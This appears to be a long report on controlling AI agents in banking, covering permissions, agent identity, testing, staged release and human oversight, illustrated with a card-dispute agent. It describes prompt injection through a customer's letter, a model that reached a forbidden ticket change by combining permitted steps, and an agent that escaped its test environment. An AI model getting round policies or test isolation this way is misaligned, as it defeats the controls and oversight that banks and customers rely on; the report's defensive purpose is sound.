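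It seems reasonable to consider mitigating factors when assigning a system to a tier, but a bank should be careful about which ones it accepts. A limit in the payment system works even when staff are busy, whereas review by an employee works only as long as the employee pays attention. If employees merely rubber-stamp recommendations, a system that recommends payments belongs in the same tier as one that makes them. A bank could record two tiers for each system, one that ignores all controls and another that allows only for controls the bank has tested. Anyone who later removes a control can then see how much depended on it.

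### Least privilege and separation of duties

Once the bank knows the tier, it can decide on permissions. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the permissions its job requires. The paying version needs to read the claim it is handling and the customer's recent card payments, and to request a refund. It doesn't need to search other customers' accounts. It also doesn't need to choose where the money goes, because a refund should always return to the card that made the payment. If the payment system fixes the destination, a fraudster who deceives the agent still can't divert the money to another account.

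The security organisation OWASP has extended the principle of least privilege to "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than the task needs. Limiting permissions doesn't ensure this, because an agent with very few permissions could still be free to decide when to use them, how often and in what order. If every card dispute needs the same four checks, a bank could write those checks as ordinary code and use the language model only to read the customer's letter. The bank would lose some flexibility, but its testers would have far fewer paths to examine.

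Permissions also have to cover any sub-agents an agent can call on. The dispute agent might start a sub-agent to look up a delivery, and that sub-agent does not need the right to pay refunds. In its June draft, the FSB applied least privilege to sub-agents as well as agents and wanted firms to be able to change or revoke permissions in real time, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The draft also favoured limits on agents' direct access to payment systems, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

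Banks have long used separation of duties to prevent one employee from both creating a payment and approving it. Theft then requires two people to collude, and the approver has a chance to catch mistakes. A bank might copy this by having a second agent approve the first agent's refunds. This would give less protection than it appears to if both agents ran on the same model, because they could misread the same letter in the same way.

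A simpler check of a different kind would add more. Before paying a refund, the payment system can confirm that the original payment exists, that the refund is no larger than that payment and that nobody has already refunded it. This check needs only a few lines of code, and it would stop the £120 double refund that the dispute agent might make when the payment system is slow to reply.

The bank also has to separate the agent from the controls on it. The agent shouldn't be able to raise its limit, edit the record of what it did or switch off the program that monitors it. The team that writes the agent's instructions shouldn't be able to raise the limit either, because the same mistake could then affect both the instructions and the limit.

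### A separate identity for each agent

To enforce any of these permissions, the payment system has to identify which program is making a request, so in practice each agent needs its own account and credentials. In its response to the FSB's draft, JPMorganChase listed agent identity, delegated authority, least-privilege access and the ability to trace an agent's actions among the practices it had identified for governing agents. The list describes what the bank considers good governance and gives no results, but it is useful evidence of what a very large bank thinks is feasible.

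If the bank takes a shortcut and lets the dispute agent log in as one of the clerks, the agent can do everything the clerk can, which may include changing a customer's address. If the agent instead shares a general account with the payroll program, the bank can't suspend the agent without stopping wages. In both cases, an investigator who finds a wrong refund can't easily tell who or what made it.

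An employee could use an agent to do things the employee has no permission to do. Suppose a trainee who has no right to pay refunds asks the agent to pay one. If the payment system checks only the agent's permissions, the refund can go through. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. The bank can prevent it by allowing only actions that both the agent and the employee have permission to take. If the agent's limit is £100, a clerk with a £500 limit could then pay up to £100 through it, and the trainee could pay nothing.

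### Why the prompt is the wrong place for a limit

The prompt is the text that a language model receives before it responds. In the dispute agent's case, it contains the bank's instructions, the customer's letter and whatever the agent has looked up. The model has been trained to give the bank's instructions more weight, but it processes all of this as text, so a dishonest customer could try to mislead it by adding a line to her letter stating that the bank has approved a £900 refund. Engineers call this prompt injection. A written instruction to stay out of unauthorised systems would have been a weak defence in the life insurer's tests that the FSB described.

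If an instruction works 99.9% of the time and 1,000 claims a day exceed the £100 limit, the agent would still break the limit about once a day. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the failures would not be random. A fraudster who finds wording that gets past the instruction can use it again and tell others, so a success rate measured on ordinary customers is a poor guide to how the agent would handle dishonest ones.

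Instructions can also make an agent worse at its job. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang et al., 2025) tested language-model agents on sales and service tasks in a simulated company. By default, the agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. Prompting improved this but often made them worse at completing their tasks. An agent that has no access to confidential files doesn't need such prompting.

When the limit is in the payment system, the agent sends that system an amount, a claim number and an identity. Ordinary code looks up the limit for that identity and rejects any larger amount. The code never receives the customer's letter, so nothing in the letter can influence it. JPMorganChase's list includes "zero-trust and runtime enforcement controls", which means checking every request when it arrives, even those from inside the bank.

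The bank still has to choose the right limits. An agent that can't pay £180 in one refund might pay £90 twice, so the limit has to apply to each claim as well as each payment. Even then, the total isn't limited. If the agent paid £100 on all 20,000 claims, the bank would lose £2 million in a day without breaching either limit, so the payment system also needs hourly and daily limits on total payments.

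No payment system can enforce a rule such as "refund only genuine claims", because deciding whether a claim is genuine is the job the bank gave the agent. The bank has to rely on the model and its instructions for that decision, and test how well they work.

### Testing a sequence of actions

A test of an agent has to cover the whole sequence of actions as well as the result. If the customer was owed £60, the tester checks that she received exactly £60, that her card still works and that nothing else in the bank's records has changed. The tester also checks the steps the agent took, including whether it read the shop's reply. An agent that pays the right amount without reading the reply is right only by chance, and it will probably pay the next false claim too.

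A sequence of actions can also break a rule even if no single action does. In one widely used test, an airline's policy forbids changes to the cheapest class of ticket. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model had upgraded a customer's ticket to a higher class and then changed the flight. The policy allowed both steps. The test counted this as a failure. Anthropic presented it as creative problem solving, but acknowledged that clever ways around a constraint could be unwelcome elsewhere. An airline might welcome this or object to it, depending on why it had the rule. A bank should look for such combinations before its customers find them.

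A good score on single steps can mislead a tester, because mistakes build up over a sequence of steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

Errors are rarely independent, but assuming that they are gives close to the lowest possible overall success rate, at least if the agent never corrects itself. The agent would complete 99% of cases correctly if all the errors fell in the same difficult cases, and 90% if no two errors ever fell in the same case. Clustering may still be worse for some customers, for example if most of the 1% of cases that failed came from people who write to the bank in Welsh.

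The agent may also handle the same claim differently on different days. *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of a British review of AI in retail finance, notes that models may answer similar questions differently, making it hard to treat customers consistently and to reconstruct what happened. Testers can measure consistency by running each case several times and counting it as a success only if every run succeeds.

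Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. One always fails on the same 10% of claims, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on any claim. If each agent handles every claim eight times, the consistent agent will succeed all eight times on 90% of claims, and the erratic one on about 43% (0.9⁸). The bank could learn which claims the consistent agent gets wrong and send those to employees, but it can't do this for the erratic agent, which is equally likely to fail on any claim.

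### How reliable agents have been in customer-service tests

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure in *τ-bench*, which tests agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that can change a shop's or an airline's database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average. When each shop task was run eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them.

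Results improved quickly in 2025. In June, a successor called *τ²-bench* added tasks at a telecoms company, where customers had to change settings on their own phones while the agent guided them. No model in the τ²-bench paper scored above 49% on those tasks. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 97%.

Progress was uneven, though. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 98% of the telecoms tasks, 86% of the shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks. In the simulated company that Huang and colleagues built, the best agents completed about 58% of tasks when they received all the information at the start, but about 35% when they had to ask for missing information over several turns of conversation.

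These models are all more than a year old and their successors are considerably stronger, so a bank shouldn't use these figures to predict how today's agents would perform. The differences between tasks are more useful, because a bank that read only the telecoms score would have expected almost no mistakes from a model that failed three in ten airline tasks. The airline test also had only 50 tasks, so chance alone could have moved the score by ten points. Simulated customers don't attempt fraud. The bank therefore needs tests built from its own disputes, including some dishonest claims.

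### Testing in a copy, then in the shadows

The bank can first run the agent in a copy of its real systems, with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. Testers can then delay a reply from the payment system to see whether the agent pays twice, cut off the feed of shops' replies, or hide instructions in a customer's letter. The copy has to be properly isolated, because an agent can escape its testing environment, as the OpenAI agent did in July.

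According to Bank of England minutes, members of the Bank's consortium wanted firms to test both the whole system and its separate parts, because one part can be updated without the others. A tester of the dispute agent might find that the classifier and the language model each work well separately, but that the language model treats a fraud score of 0.5 as proof of fraud.

Testing can't easily rule out rare failures. If an agent passes all of *n* independent tests, the tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in *n*. To show that it wrongly blocks an innocent customer's card in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the bank would need about 30,000 representative tests with no wrong blocks. If the bank handles 20,000 disputes a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean about two wrong blocks a day.

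The easiest way to get so many realistic cases is shadow running, in which the agent receives live claims and records what it would do, but employees make the actual decisions. Two days of shadow running would provide 40,000 cases. Someone then has to compare the decisions, which takes a lot of work. If the agent and the employees each got 2% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently of each other, they would disagree on about 780 claims a day. They would make the same mistake on about eight more, which the comparison would not reveal. Shared mistakes would be more common if the agent had learned from the employees' past decisions. The bank should therefore also check some of the cases on which the agent and the employees agreed.

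Shadow running can't show how people would respond to the agent, because its decisions have no effect. If the agent would have asked a customer for a receipt, the firm doesn't learn what she would have replied. Fraudsters also have no reason to study an agent that isn't paying anyone.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Only real payments can reveal those problems, so the bank should begin with few of them. It might let the agent settle a random 1% of eligible claims, or up to 200 a day. At 200 claims a day and a 2% error rate, the agent would make about four wrong decisions a day. After four weeks it would have settled 5,600 claims, with about 112 errors if the rate was 2% and about 168 if it was 3%, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. Random selection matters because a manager who wants the pilot to succeed may pick easy claims.

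A small pilot is more likely to reveal faults that affect many kinds of dispute than faults confined to a few. If the agent misread the order numbers of the retailer that accounts for 100 disputes a day, the pilot would include only about one of those disputes each day. The bank could include more claims from large retailers and then correct for this when it estimates the overall error rate. It should also allow time for complaints to arrive before it judges the results. Shops may take weeks to contest a refund, so a two-week pilot can end with excellent results even though many complaints are still to come.

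Before a pilot starts, the bank should write down what would make it expand the pilot, hold it or go back. Otherwise the decision falls to people who have already promised savings. Morrison Foerster mention approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates", which means someone has to agree before the agent moves to the next stage. The bank also has to confirm that the version it approved is running everywhere. The broker Knight Capital's losses in 2012 began with old code on one of eight servers.

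### Reassessing the agent after a change

Approval applies to the agent as it was on the day of the test. A new model is an obvious reason to test again, though the bank may depend on the vendor to tell it about the change. A new instruction, tool or permission can matter just as much. If the bank raised the refund limit from £100 to £500, each mistake could cost five times as much, even though the agent's code stayed the same. If another program started using the agent's fraud label to assess mortgage applications, a previously harmless misclassification could lead to a refused mortgage.

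Some important changes happen outside the software. If the bank closes the team that used to settle disputes by hand, it can no longer switch the agent off for a day without building up a backlog of 20,000 claims. A model can also get worse without being altered, because customers change what they buy and fraudsters change what they write, which practitioners call drift. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that some members stressed how hard it is to locate drift within a chain of agents. A bank that keeps separate test results for each part of the chain at least knows where to start looking.

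Somebody has to decide which changes are material, and the team proposing a change will usually think it isn't material. A bank can reduce disputes by listing in advance the changes that always count, such as any change to the model, the tools or the permissions. For smaller edits, it can automatically rerun a fixed set of old cases and investigate any that come out differently. It also needs a regular full review, because many small edits can together change the agent substantially.

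### Can traditional validation keep up?

All this testing takes time, and some firms doubt that their current methods will be adequate. The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025, one with the largest international banks, one with other British banks and one with insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants thought the traditional approach to validation "wouldn't be sustainable in its current form" as generative AI and agents spread. Under that approach, validators try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which participants considered neither tenable nor fully effective for increasingly complex models.

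Several of them suggested more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of the whole system. Some also wanted the regulator to share examples of good and bad practice, or to convene experts to agree on some. They were not asking for looser rules, and several praised SS1/23 as pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

The summary doesn't include the number of participants who held each view or the names of their firms. The participants also had something to gain, since a bank that wants to launch agents faster will naturally find validation too slow. The Bank of England recorded mixed views on whether firms' risk departments were too cautious, and gave a shortage of AI skills as one possible reason for their caution. To the extent that the shortage is the cause, hiring more validators would help as much as changing the validation method.

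The complaint about understanding is harder to dismiss. A validator can trace a credit score through a formula, but nobody can trace in the same way why a large language model classed one customer's letter as credible and another's as doubtful. The participants propose shifting effort towards comparing a model's results with real outcomes and monitoring it in use. Both were already parts of validation in 2011, so the proposals are less of a break with the past than they sound. In June, the consortium's members similarly stressed the importance of outcome-based validation.

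A validator who doesn't understand how a model works has less basis for predicting what it will do in untested cases. Good results on 30,000 past disputes show how the agent handles similar disputes, but a new kind of fraud may not resemble any of them. Permissions can partly make up for this, because a £100 limit in the payment system applies to unfamiliar claims too. They offer much less protection to a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, so the bank has to rely on its tests or on a person reviewing the case.

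## When should a person approve an action, and when is watching enough?

A bank that wants people to check the dispute agent's work has to decide whether they check it before the agent acts or while it runs. Under human-in-the-loop oversight, a reviewer sees each claim and the agent's proposed refund, and can approve, change or reject the refund before the bank pays it. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the person watching needs the authority and practical ability to intervene. They mostly see totals and alerts, and can more easily change what the agent does next than undo what it has just done.

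Organisations define "human on the loop" differently. *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from the non-profit industry body AI Forum New Zealand, describes it as monitoring behaviour and outputs in real time. The FSB's June draft describes it as intervention "periodically or only where necessary". A manager who looked at a sample of refunds every Friday might fit the FSB's description, even though the agent would have settled 140,000 disputes between checks. When a firm says it has a human on the loop, useful questions are how often that person looks and how quickly they can stop the system.

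The FSB draft distinguishes six common forms of oversight, which a firm can combine.

| Form | What the person sees | When | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | One case and the proposed action | Before the action takes effect | The action itself |
| Human-on-the-loop | Totals, samples and cases the system refers to them | While the system runs | Later actions, and finished ones the firm can reverse |
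| AI-in-the-loop | Alerts from another program | When that program detects a problem | The same as on the loop |
| Human-in-command | Reports on the system as a whole | Before launch and at reviews | The system's purpose, limits and autonomy |
| Kill switch | Signs of a failure | During the failure | Whether the system continues, and how much it does alone |
| Contestability | A customer's appeal | After the customer learns of the decision | The decision in that case, if the firm can still undo it |

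The first form is the only one in which a person approves every action before it affects a customer. The FSB said it might suit tasks such as approving health insurance claims, because accuracy matters more there than speed. The FSB intended human-in-command for highly autonomous systems such as agents.

### How many people would it take?

Approving 20,000 claims a day at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people reviewing for eight hours without a break. Three minutes is enough to compare the agent's summary with the main evidence. Reading everything the agent wrote would take closer to five.

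If reviewers cost £20 an hour, the bank would spend £20,000 a day to prevent mistakes that send about £24,000 a day to the wrong party. Even if the reviewers caught every mistake, the bank would save only about £4,000 a day. This calculation leaves out harm to customers, such as a blocked card, which could justify spending more on review than the refunds are worth.

Even a small shortage of reviewers would also create a large backlog over time. If 20,000 claims arrived each day and reviewers could approve only 19,000, the backlog would reach 20,000 claims after 20 days. By then, a British bank would be missing the next-day deadline for refunding many unauthorised payments.

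Watching needs far fewer people, but they can't follow individual cases. An agent that works around the clock settles about 14 disputes a minute. If it began to pay every claim, the hourly total would jump, but it would still pay about 140 claims before a person who noticed within ten minutes could stop it. A fault confined to a retailer with 100 disputes a day would add only about four wrong decisions an hour, which nobody is likely to spot among the hour's 830 disputes. In its draft, the FSB warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff being aware or able to intervene quickly, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Automated monitors can look for smaller patterns, but a person still has to decide what to do about them.

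### Choosing which actions must wait

Most banks will therefore want approval for only some actions. In its June draft, the FSB suggested approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. For transactions above a certain value, it suggested approval or dual authorisation, which normally means two people must agree.

A threshold is the easiest trigger to write, but it mainly protects the bank's money. Suppose 1,000 of the day's claims exceed £100 and average £300. Reviewing them would take 50 hours and cover a quarter of the £1.2 million claimed. But if the agent errs equally often on large and small claims, the reviewers would see only 20 of its 400 wrong decisions. The threshold doesn't protect a customer who wrongly loses a £60 claim, and a fraudster who learns of it can avoid review by claiming £95.

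The bank could instead require approval for actions it can't undo, whatever the sum. Approval is most useful when a mistake would do serious harm but a delay would not. Closing a customer's account usually meets both conditions. Blocking a card often doesn't, because a thief who has the card can keep spending while the request waits for approval. The bank might do better to let the agent block the card at once and have an employee check the case within minutes.

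A third option is to send reviewers the claims the agent is least certain about. If the 1,000 least certain claims contained half of the agent's mistakes, reviewers would see 200 wrong decisions in the same 50 hours, ten times as many as with the threshold.

An agent's confidence is a useful guide to when a person should step in only if the agent is uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. In a response to the FSB's consultation, Shankar objected that the draft had no test of whether oversight is independent of the system it oversees. One of the draft's triggers for human intervention was a low confidence score on the AI's output. An agent that misread a retailer's order numbers might be quite confident in its reading, and then this trigger would not bring any of the affected claims to a reviewer. A convincing letter from a fraudster could also raise the agent's confidence.

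The bank can reduce this dependence with triggers that the agent doesn't calculate, such as a sudden rise in claims against one shop or conflicting results from the fraud classifier and the language model. It can also send reviewers a random sample of cases, which will include some that nobody had reason to suspect.

The bank also needs a way to detect when a trigger applies. If it leaves this to the agent, the agent may fail to ask for approval. Ramasamy, another respondent to the consultation, proposed "Action Authority Envelopes", which are technically enforced boundaries on what a system may do by itself. Actions outside the boundary would wait for a person, and any sub-agents would inherit the same boundary. For the dispute agent, the payment system could hold every refund request above £100 until a reviewer released it.

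Ramasamy also pointed out that several low-risk components can together produce a high-risk action. For example, an older program at the bank blocks any card labelled "probable fraud". If the bank required approval only when the agent asked to block a card, the requirement would never apply, because the older program does the blocking. The bank has to require approval for any card block, whichever program requests it.

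Suppose the bank reviews the 1,000 largest claims, the 1,000 least certain and another 200 chosen at random. Even if no claim falls into more than one group, this takes 110 hours a day, or about 14 reviewers instead of 125. If those reviewers never made a mistake, they would correct about 220 of the 400 wrong decisions. The other 180 would reach customers, and the bank would have to find them later through samples and complaints.

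The FSB draft also suggested triggers for changing the form of oversight when performance changes. For example, a bank might require approval for every claim if the agent's error rate exceeds 4%. But the bank would then need 125 trained reviewers the next morning. Unless it keeps that many available, it would be more realistic to require approval only for the type of claim that has gone wrong, or to pause that type altogether.

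### Approving rules instead of cases

People can oversee many more cases if they approve the rules that decide them. The FSB's June draft included a case study of a large international bank that built an agent to propose rules for detecting fraud. According to The Asian Banker, the agent works on top of a system that monitors more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, card and online payments, and digital banking. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect.

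The bank says the system took three months to build in-house and has helped to develop or update three quarters of its card fraud rules and to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period of 2025. The FSB offered its case studies as illustrations of practice, and the figures are the bank's own, so they are weak evidence of how much the agent or its reviewers contributed. Losses might have fallen partly because criminals changed their targets or because the bank improved other controls. The number of proposed rules that analysts rejected, and what those rules would have done, would be better evidence of what the approvals added.

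Reviewing a rule once can take far less work than approving every action it covers. For example, an agent might propose declining any online payment above £200 that comes from a new phone and goes to a shop the customer has never used. An analyst might spend two hours studying the rule and testing it on last month's payments. If 1,000 payments a day match the rule, approving them individually would take 50 hours every day. Analysts can also see patterns in a month of payments that they would miss when reviewing one payment at a time.

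The analyst doesn't see the customer. If 100 of those 1,000 payments are fraudulent, the rule reduces fraud losses but also declines 900 genuine payments a day. A bank can always reduce fraud losses by declining more payments, but that figure leaves out the harm to customers whose genuine payments are declined. A rule might also mainly affect people who have just replaced a stolen phone, and its overall accuracy wouldn't show this. Before approving a rule, the analyst therefore needs to know how many genuine payments it would decline and to read a sample of them.

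Wrongly approving a rule also has longer-lasting effects than wrongly approving a single case, such as a refund, because the system repeats the mistake until somebody changes the rule. Even a good rule can become bad as customers and criminals change their habits. Giving each rule an expiry date would force someone to look at it again.

The Asian Banker describes the case as the most hands-on of the six forms because people approve every rule. But the bank declines a customer's payment at the till without anyone looking at it. A firm that reports human-in-the-loop oversight should therefore say whether people approve its rules or its individual decisions.

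This method suits fraud detection because the agent only writes the rules, and ordinary software can apply them the same way each time. The dispute agent reads letters and judges whether customers are telling the truth. Staff could approve the agent's written instructions, but they wouldn't know how it would apply them to the next letter. The bank could still turn some of the agent's work into rules, such as paying any claim under £20 from a customer who has made no other claim that year, and keep the agent for the rest.

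### What happened to review when software output doubled

AI has already given software companies much more work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

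The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | About 19% | About 84% |
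| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of reviews that were approvals without comment rose from about 56% before the increase to about 69% afterwards. This pattern would be expected if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and used quick approvals to get through the remaining changes. An approval without comment may still be careful, since a good change needs no correction.

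The company didn't see an obvious fall in quality, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly. Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the measure may have missed the damage. He and colleagues caution that it doesn't capture every defect or incident, or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company's figures may not be typical, because it was unusually keen on AI, set no limit on spending on the tools, and deliberately moved some review to automated tools.

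For a bank, the change in how people reviewed is more informative than the steady quality. A software team can often reverse a faulty change, but a bank may not recover a refund the customer has spent. If the dispute agent handled twice as many claims with the same number of reviewers, the bank could still report that a person had approved every large claim, even if each approval now took 90 seconds. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which work can go ahead without human review, and setting targets for how thoroughly people review as well as how much they review. A bank could cap the number of cases per reviewer and hold any excess until the next day, within the legal deadline.

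### Article 14 and an agent that finishes in seconds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It lists five abilities that the system must give the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The dispute agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that declined loan applications in seconds would be, and the same difficulties would apply to both.

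The overseer must first be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The overseer can study the test results before the agent handles any claims, so the agent's speed doesn't prevent understanding. Monitoring still works across many cases, but a new fault will harm some customers before the overseer detects it.

The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This warning applies best to someone who reads a recommendation and then decides. When the agent pays a refund in seconds, nobody makes a separate decision about that case. But the person watching the totals may show the same bias by assuming that the agent is working well because no alert has sounded.

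The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. An overseer can do this after the agent finishes, as long as "output" includes the payments and blocks as well as the letter, because the letter alone would not reveal a double refund.

Under the fourth, the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A bank can decide in advance to keep certain claims away from the agent. Disregarding a recommendation is easy, but once the agent has sent the money, the bank can only try to get it back. A lender can withdraw a wrongful refusal the next morning, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

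Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or stop the system in a safe state, with a stop button or similar procedure. If an agent finishes in seconds, the overseer will usually press the button too late to protect the current customer, but can still protect the next one. The bank also has to define the safe state. If the agent stops after blocking a card but before ordering a replacement, the customer may be worse off than if it had finished.

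Three of the five abilities therefore remain useful mainly for overseeing the whole system, while overriding and stopping lose much of their value for individual actions. Delaying the actions could restore some of that value. If the bank held each refund for two hours, about 1,700 would be waiting at any time, and an employee who found a fault could cancel the affected ones. Most customers would hardly notice. But a delay only helps if a person or program checks the refunds while they wait, and delaying a card block could give a thief more time to use the card.

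Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision by a high-risk system. Its strictest requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For lending and insurance, the law leaves more room to choose between approval and monitoring.

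### Where regulators disagree

Regulators differ on how much they expect from approval. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB's June draft described monitoring every agent decision in real time as impractical and pointed towards human-in-command for agents. Britain's FCA also starts from overall accountability, since the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply whether or not an employee approved a particular refund.

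In its final guidance in October, the FSB put more weight on approval. It called for risk-based triggers, according to The Express Tribune. FINRA had already suggested something similar to brokers.

Critics of human-in-the-loop oversight have a strong case when it requires a person to approve every action, because the volume leaves little time for each one. They can also argue that a weak approval is worse than none, because it gives managers false confidence and someone to blame. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each claim approves or rejects 160 a day. If one of those decisions turns out to be a £3,000 mistake, the bank can point to the reviewer's name on the record, even though the bank set the pace.

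Accountability alone is weak in a different way, because it usually takes effect after the harm. A bank that knows it will answer for mistakes has a reason to build a better agent, but disciplining a manager in March doesn't help a customer who couldn't pay the rent in January. Requiring approval beforehand can prevent such a mistake, so it seems worth keeping for the few actions that could do serious and lasting harm.

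The two positions differ less than they seem to. Although the FSB draft expressed doubts about reviewing each decision, it included approval for high-risk actions and large transactions. It also said that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring, and that oversight is effective only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. DIGIT reported that the final guidance also asks for oversight in proportion to a system's risks, complexity and autonomy. Neither version suggests that a person should approve every refund.

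The remaining disagreement is about how many actions should wait for a person's approval. A bank could resolve part of it by sending a random half of its large claims for approval, letting the agent settle the other half alone, and comparing the wrong decisions and delays in each group after complaints had arrived. If approval made little difference, the bank would have good reason to move those reviewers to other cases.

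## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Approval helps only if reviewers change the decisions that are wrong and leave the rest alone. Automation bias can lead them to accept wrong advice, such as a proposal to pay a refund on a false claim. They can also override correct advice, for example by refusing a refund the customer was owed. Researchers often attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs better, but the reviewer may simply have misread a receipt.

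Needless overrides matter because the dispute agent gets 19,600 of its 20,000 daily cases right. Suppose reviewers check every case and correct half of the 400 wrong ones, which leaves 200. If they also overturn 1% of the right ones, they add 196 new errors. The bank then spends about £20,000 a day on reviewers' time to end up with 396 wrong decisions instead of 400.

The agent makes 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if reviewers correct wrong decisions at more than 49 times the rate at which they overturn right ones. The required ratio rises as the agent improves. If its error rate fell to 1%, the same reviewers would correct 100 of its 200 mistakes and create 198 new ones, leaving the bank with 298 errors, compared with 200 if it had no reviewers.

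Some errors do more harm than others. A bank might accept several needless delays to prevent one wrongful account closure. But it has to count both kinds of error before making that choice, and the EU's AI Act warns overseers only about automation bias.

### Judges, radiologists and lenders

Many American judges receive a computed risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant, so courts faced this problem before banks had agents. A 2018 study by Stevenson, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, cites several studies in which people frequently overrode such tools' recommendations.

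Some overrides were better than others. In one study in that review, researchers added details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation, to a model that predicted judges' decisions. The details improved predictions for judges who performed well and worsened them for judges who performed badly. The better judges seem to have used relevant information that the risk score lacked.

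Doctors have shown the opposite failing by following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong so often, so the results show how far people can be misled rather than how often it happens.

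The largest experiment on lending decisions, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from one of the versions or with none, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.

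The professionals followed the fair and the generic AI equally often, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

The professionals also gave the AI's advice little weight. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences shaped their choices as much with the AI as without it.

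The experiment presented applicants as a few lines in a table, and a real lender would know more about them, but the contrast with the radiologists is still useful. A warning to trust the AI less might have helped the radiologists, but it would probably have cost the lenders money. Reviewers need to know when to disagree with the AI, and they can't learn that from general advice about trust.

### People overseeing agents

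Recent experiments test how people review an AI system's actions rather than its advice. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. Each made 12 decisions, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions. Many of these actions looked harmless on their own. In one example, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but it has built the file from records that the user said the auditor must not see.

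The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different display.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
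| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe actions when they saw the kind of short prompt that many agents use today. They approved considerably fewer when they were given more information. Rearranging the same facts may have reduced approvals further, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. The volunteers also refused slightly more legitimate actions with each change to the display.

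That rise would matter more at a bank where 2% of proposals are wrong instead of half. If the bank's reviewers behaved exactly like these volunteers, moving from the short description to the best display would raise the mistakes they caught from 180 to about 303 a day, and the right decisions they rejected from about 1,630 to 2,780. Real reviewers would surely reject far fewer proposals once they learned that nearly all were sound, but they might also catch fewer mistakes for the same reason.

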